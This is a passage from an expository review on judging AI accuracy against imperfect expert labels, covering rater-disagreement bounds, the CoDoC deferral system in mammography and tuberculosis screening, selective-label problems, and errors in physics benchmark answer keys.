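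In this case the model would still not count as superhuman under the method, since the radiologists' approximate upper bound is √0.822 = 90.7 percent. But the method can fail in other cases. Suppose every radiologist is right on the easier half of the films, and each is independently right only 40 percent of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 70 percent. A vote of three is right on just 35.2 percent of the hard films, or 67.6 percent of all films. A model that predicts this vote perfectly scores 100 percent against it, while the upper bound for the radiologists is 91.7 percent even with self-pairs included. The method would classify the model as superhuman although its true accuracy, 67.6 percent, is lower than the average radiologist's.

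*Effect of dependent errors* points out that when a test is scored against an imperfect reference, shared errors can inflate the score and still leave it below the true accuracy. If skin folds misled both radiologists on 5 percent of films, and each were still right 80 percent of the time overall, they would agree on 74.7 percent of films. That is more than the 68 percent expected with independent errors, but less than 80. So knowing that errors overlap isn't enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

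### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement can rule out some accuracies without any assumption about how errors are related. If two people give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one is right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, extends this idea to list every set of scores consistent with the recorded answers.

A radiologist checks ten films for an effusion. Before we see any answers, there are 286 possible combinations of three numbers: how many films show an effusion, how many of those the radiologist gets right, and how many of the others the radiologist gets right. If the radiologist reports an effusion on four films and none on the other six, only 35 combinations remain, because between zero and four of the positive reports can be correct and between zero and six of the negative ones (5 × 7 = 35). This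 excludes 88 percent of the combinations, but the radiologist could still have got anything from none to all ten films right.

A second rater narrows the range of possible accuracy. If two raters disagree on a share d of yes/no questions, their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − d/2. After discussion, the researchers in TASTE disagreed with outside colleagues on 51 percent of preferences. If each pair of proposals has a right answer, the average accuracy of the two sides was at most 74.5 percent.

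The difference between two raters' accuracies also can't exceed d. If a radiologist and a model disagree on 3 percent of films, deferring every film can't raise or lower accuracy by more than 3 points. If the fee for deferring a film is equivalent to 4 points of accuracy, a hospital can tell that deferring every film isn't worthwhile without knowing who is right more often. Deferring only some films could still be worthwhile if the two disagree more often on those. In the example with skin folds, the radiologist and the model disagree on 26 percent of films, which is consistent with accuracies of 80 percent for the radiologist and 90 percent for the model, or the reverse.

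Corrada-Emmanuel uses the same logic to build an alarm for AI models that grade other models' answers. In his example, GPT-4 and a combined vote of the people who built the dataset each judged 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first answer, the second, or a tie. The builders chose a tie ten times and GPT-4 three times. Whatever the right answers were, the two judges could not both have been more than 46 percent accurate on each of the three kinds of pair. If a user required at least 50 percent on each, the alarm would go off.

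The alarm wouldn't show which judge had failed, or whether the comparisons had right answers at all. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that it also can't detect errors on which raters agree. He proposes that researchers who build reference labels from disagreeing experts should at least report the highest minimum accuracy that the disagreements allow. This would be more informative than the rate of agreement alone, but it is only an upper limit, and it would be high for experts who share many mistakes.

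### A small set of trusted labels

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting true labels for a small number of cases where possible, to check the assumptions. Suppose a hospital obtains them for 200 randomly chosen films, from a source other than the radiologists. If two radiologists with 80 percent accuracy made independent errors, we would expect both to be wrong on about 8 of these films. If they shared the mistake about skin folds, the expected number would be about 22. That difference is large enough to show that their errors are not independent, which the three-rater formula could not show.

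The same films can test the assumption behind the model's lower bound. A vote of three radiologists would be wrong on about 26 of the 200 films. The model with independent errors would be right on about 24 of those 26, and the model that copies the radiologists would be right on about 5. A few trusted labels would also show which of the two mirror-image solutions is correct.

Trusted labels make some corrections possible even when errors overlap. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* explains that if an annotator's error rates are known, one can correct that annotator's overall results without assuming that different annotators' errors are independent. In the version of the example where 45 percent of films show a collapsed lung, a radiologist reports a collapse on 88.9 percent of the films that show one and, because of the skin folds, on 27.3 percent of those that don't.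 The radiologist reports a collapse on 55 percent of all films, so the true share is

(0.55 − 0.273) / (0.889 − 0.273) = 0.45

whereas Dawid and Skene's model put it at 58 percent. The correction would fail at another hospital where skin folds were rarer, because the radiologist would raise fewer false alarms there.

Two hundred films are too few to find uncommon mistakes. If a shared mistake affected 1 percent of films, we would expect it on only two of the 200, with a 13 percent chance that it appeared on none.

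## Reference labels that do not come from expert opinion

To get trusted labels for 200 films, a hospital needs evidence beyond another reading of them. It can test the patients, wait to see who falls ill, or look up what happened to them. In mathematics and physics, someone can often check the answer directly.

| Source of the label | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Whether the sampled tissue contains cancer | A needle or surgery, so doctors need a reason to do it |
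| Laboratory test | Whether a substance or microbe is present in a sample | Money, and errors when the sample contains too little |
| Follow-up | Whether disease comes to light within a set period | Years of waiting, and patients who drop out of sight |
| Recorded outcome | An event such as a hospital admission | Little to collect, but the event may not be what the expert was judging |
| Formal or computational check | Whether a proof follows from its premises, or a number is right | A question precise enough to have a checkable answer |

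Most of these labels still depend partly on people. A pathologist has to interpret the biopsy, for example. But the pathologist looks at cells and the radiologist at a film, so there is less reason to expect them to make the same mistake. Instruments also have faults, and the guidelines in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* warn that an instrument may work less well for some groups of patients than for others.

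### How CoDoC chooses between model and clinician

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a deferral system called CoDoC largely against labels that do not come from expert opinion. CoDoC leaves the existing diagnostic model unchanged, because regulators often require medical AI to stay in a fixed form. Its rejector receives only the model's confidence score, not the image. The model reports disease whenever that score is above a threshold. The rejector learns from past cases, each of which includes the score, the reference label and the clinician's answer.

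CoDoC balances sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, against specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much each counts. Accuracy alone would be a poor goal in screening, because fewer than 2 in 100 women screened in Britain turn out to have breast cancer.

When a woman's score is just above the threshold, the model would call her back for more tests. Deferring these cases helps each time the clinician clears a healthy woman and hurts each time the clinician misses a cancer. Below the threshold, deferring helps when the clinician catches a cancer and hurts when the clinician raises a false alarm. CoDoC estimates these gains and losses at every score and defers wherever the gains are larger. Since few past cases share the same score, it smooths the estimates over neighbouring scores. An older method that searched for the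 best cut-offs did about as well on large datasets and worse on a small one.

### CoDoC's results

The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, in percent, for four of the comparisons. The tuberculosis rows show the commercial system that gained most from CoDoC and the strongest of the five systems.

| Test | Reference label | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to two readers and an arbiter | Cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
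| New York mammograms, deferring to one reader | Positive biopsy within 120 days | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Tuberculosis, system 3 | Xpert test | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, system 5 | Xpert test | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The tuberculosis data have the best reference for this purpose. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and an Xpert test, a laboratory test for the bacterium's genetic material. They took the test whatever their X-ray looked like, so the radiologists had no influence over who got a label. For three of the five commercial systems, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent compared with the system alone, at about the same sensitivity, by deferring between a quarter and about a third of cases.

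The other two systems were the strongest, and CoDoC did not improve on them. In the last row of the table, specificity rises but sensitivity falls. To test whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the rejector on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even with this advantage, it barely beat the two systems alone. No rule based only on the score could have gained much, though a rejector that also used the X-ray might have.

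The UK test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may arbitrate. Deferring to this process only when needed cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual process, with equivalent detection. The specificities in their results imply a smaller reduction of about 20 percent, from 3.9 to 3.1 false positives per 100 healthy women.

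These results all come from replaying old records, so no clinician worked with CoDoC. The study also assumes that clinicians read each image without seeing the AI's output, but hospitals often don't use such tools that way. A radiologist may also notice a disease other than tuberculosis on a chest X-ray, and scoring against the Xpert reference doesn't count that finding.

Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that growing the bacteria from sputum would be a better reference than Xpert, but argue that Xpert's errors affect the AI and the radiologists alike. That holds if the errors are unrelated to whether the AI or the radiologists are right, and they then only shrink the measured gap between the two. But if Xpert tends to miss mild disease, and either the AI or the radiologists are better at spotting it, the better of the two will be marked wrong on some cases they got right.

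### When the radiologist decides who gets a biopsy

Of the 14,148 examinations in the New York data, 13,780 came from patients who had no biopsy, and all of these are labeled cancer-free. The decision to biopsy usually starts with a radiologist, so these labels can still depend on expert opinion.

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. The radiologist recalls 80 of them for further tests, and only recalled women have a biopsy. A model whose output nobody acts on flags 85 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 the radiologist missed.

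| | Recalled, with biopsy | Not recalled, no biopsy | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Radiologist catches | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Model catches | 75 | 10 | 85 |

The hospital's records contain only the 80 cancers in the first column. The radiologist's sensitivity on those cancers is 100 percent, and the model's is 75/80, or 94 percent. Their true sensitivities are 80 and 85 percent. The model's 10 extra detections count as false alarms. A deferral system trained on these records would learn that the radiologist never misses a cancer.

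Every biopsy result in this example is correct, but the radiologist's opinion still influences the reference labels because it determines which results exist. A more careful pathologist would not remove that influence.

The New York figures seem to show this effect. The radiologists there caught 96.7 percent of cancers, missing about one of the roughly 30 in the test set. In the UK data, where the reference includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, the first reader caught 62.7 percent. The patients, readers and screening methods differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a woman seldom has a biopsy within 120 days of a mammogram her radiologist called normal, so most of the missed cancers would never have entered the New York reference. CoDoC's gain in New York is therefore weaker evidence than its gain in the UK.

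### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Follow-up helps because a missed cancer usually grows until someone notices it. Suppose follow-up finds 10 of the 20 missed cancers, and the model had flagged 5 of them. The reference now contains 90 cancers, of which the radiologist and the model each caught 80. If follow-up finds more than half of the missed cancers, and the model had flagged half of those, the model correctly ranks above the radiologist.

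A drawback of waiting longer is that some of the cancers that appear will be new. If another 50 women develop cancers that weren't there at the time of the mammogram, and neither the radiologist nor the model flagged them, the measured sensitivities fall to 53 and 57 percent. The ranking is still right, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 months of follow-up to test a Google model on mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The study compares the model with human readers and does not involve deferral. Cancer appeared in 2,001 women. The original screening found 876 of these cancers, 336 appeared between screenings, and the next screening, about three years later, found 789.

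Against all 2,001 cancers, the model's sensitivity was 54.1 percent and the first reader's was 43.7 percent. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3 percent compared with 95.2), but within the 5-point margin the researchers had set beforehand. For every 1,000 women, the model would have caught about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and recalled about 10 more women. Among women attending for the first time, it recalled 7.1 percent and the first reader recalled 11.8 percent. In a simulation where the model replaced the second reader, total reading time fell by 32 percent and the programme detected at least 17.7 percent more cancers.

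To allow comparison with studies that have shorter follow-up, Kelly and colleagues also scored the model against only the cancers found at the original screening. The same model's sensitivity rose from 54.1 to 91.3 percent. Like the biopsy example, this reference favours the readers because it leaves out the cancers that the screening missed. The model had flagged about 280 of the women whose cancers appeared later, and all of those flags count as false alarms under the shorter reference.

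Some of those 280 flags count as correct under the longer reference even though they marked the wrong spot. The model flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but only 58 percent of these flags marked the right spot. For cancers found at the next screening, the figure was 53 percent. So the model located roughly one in seven of the later cancers. The other flags may be lucky false alarms, or the model may have picked up signs that a woman was at higher risk. Readers at the time didn't mark suspicious spots digitally, so nobody can apply this stricter test to them.

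Relying on follow-up also excludes people. To be sure that women labelled healthy were healthy, the researchers left out most women who had no later screening, and they acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances made it hard to attend.

Because of this delay, when the team ran the model alongside normal screening at 12 sites in 2023 and 2024, its threshold rested on data from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks the model would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The likely causes included changes in equipment and in the readers' habits. No follow-up results could exist yet, so the team again used the readers' behaviour as the standard until outcomes arrived, resetting the threshold and aiming to keep the model's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the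 first reader's.

### Outcomes that exist only if the expert acts

Cancer tends to become apparent eventually, whatever the radiologist said, but some outcomes can be observed only if an expert makes a particular decision. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail. This is the selective labels problem, a term that researchers credit to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the problem to evaluation data "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

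One way around the problem is to use differences between experts. If two radiologists see similar patients and one orders biopsies more readily, that radiologist's records include biopsy results for some patients whom the other would have sent home. Another method gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. Both methods fail for any kind of patient whom no expert tests, because there are no results to compare or weight.

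De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using the experts' own decisions to fill such gaps. If experienced doctors never order a test for a certain kind of patient, perhaps they know that those patients don't need it. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, turned this into a method for records in which only one expert saw each case:

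1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions.
2. Pick out the cases where it predicts one decision with, say, more than 95 percent confidence.
3. Keep those where the prediction doesn't depend on just one or two experts, by checking how much it would change if a single expert's past decisions counted slightly more.
4. Use the experts' decision as the label for these cases and the recorded outcome for the rest, and train the final model on the combined labels.

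They also describe a deferral version, which hands the consistent cases to a human and trains the model on the others.

But experts may be consistent because they share a mistake. The films with skin folds, which every radiologist misreads, would pass the consistency test. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no one can use records of human decisions to tell correct shared beliefs from wrong ones, and they tested what happens when the beliefs are wrong.

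This test used the vital signs of real emergency patients and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. Models were scored by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5. A model trained only on recorded outcomes scored about 0.80. With the combined labels, the score rose to about 0.86, even when the experts often turned away one group of patients who needed care. It also held up when half the experts turned away every woman, but fell to 0.60 when all 20 did. A version that follows the predicted expert decision on consistent cases, and so should perform much like deferring those cases to the experts, scored 0.54.

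De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether adding the experts' labels changes how often the model selects people from different groups, which would be a warning sign of shared bias. When all the experts shared the bias, the gap between women's and men's selection rates changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the milder cases. But a large shift could also mean that the experts were correcting a bias in the outcomes. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that existing records alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that finding out may take a dedicated experiment.

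### Outcomes that measure something else

Even a complete and accurate record of outcomes can be the wrong reference for an expert who was judging something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county's model predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The call workers judge whether the child is at risk, and many children at risk can stay at home if the family gets help.

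Suppose call workers flag 100 children, all of whom are at risk. Family support keeps 60 of them safely at home, and authorities remove the other 40. If removal is the reference label, 60 of the call workers' flags count as errors. A model that flagged only the 40 removed children would score perfectly, and a deferral system would learn to ignore the call workers, even though they had recognised every child at risk.

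The help causes part of this mismatch by preventing the outcome that would have confirmed the call worker's correct warning. An expert's decision can also make a wrong judgement look right. If a doctor expects an unconscious patient not to recover and withdraws treatment, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction.

In the county's records of 46,544 calls, a model trained on removals gave too little priority to cases in which social workers later confirmed the report or offered services. A model trained on the call workers' decisions did better on those cases but much worse at predicting removals. A model trained on the combined labels did better than the first on confirmed reports and services and predicted removals about as well. This is encouraging, but confirming a report and offering services are both decisions by social workers. They had better evidence than the call workers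 because they had visited the family, but they may share some of the same assumptions about which families are dangerous.

Sometimes the mismatch arises because the label is taken from a convenient record. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a programme for patients with complex needs that used health care costs as a proxy for illness. In the United States, Black patients often incur lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicted costs perfectly could still put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. Measured against costs, a doctor who correctly picked the sicker patients would have appeared to make mistakes.

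### Physics answers that someone can recalculate

The result of a physics calculation doesn't depend on who decides to act on it or how long anyone waits, but experts still write the answer key, and they make mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers by AI models on six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 apparent errors they traced to a cause, only 19 were mistakes by the model, while 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer and 95 from faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because it appeared in the key as √6P/18, which is the same number.

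For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This saved effort but could not reveal questions where the model had given the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions among those reviewed is therefore weak evidence about the benchmarks as a whole.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. They asked for answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess, and turned formulas into numbers so that equivalent formulas would not look like different answers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, answered 49 correctly.

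Astra at first seemed to have done worse, because several more of its answers differed from the key and the researchers marked them wrong. When they rechecked these answers with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, the physicists' corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Re-examining only the disputed answers can miss errors that both sources share, as happens when doctors review only the cases where they disagree with an AI. The risk is smaller here, because two faulty calculations will rarely produce the same long number unless both use the same wrong formula from the literature.

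The correction was possible because each problem had one definite answer and the physicists could redo the calculation that led to it. A specialist who had made a mistake could find the faulty step and see why it was wrong, without having to trust Astra's result or be outvoted by colleagues. The retina specialists who argued over a spot on a photograph couldn't check their judgments this way, because looking at the photograph again might only repeat the mistake.

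Chandra and colleagues also have the impression that AI agents lack physicists' taste in problems, and that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details a human might find uninteresting. The researchers say they cannot quantify this. If a physicist and Astra disagreed about which problem was worth working on, they could not settle it by redoing a calculation.
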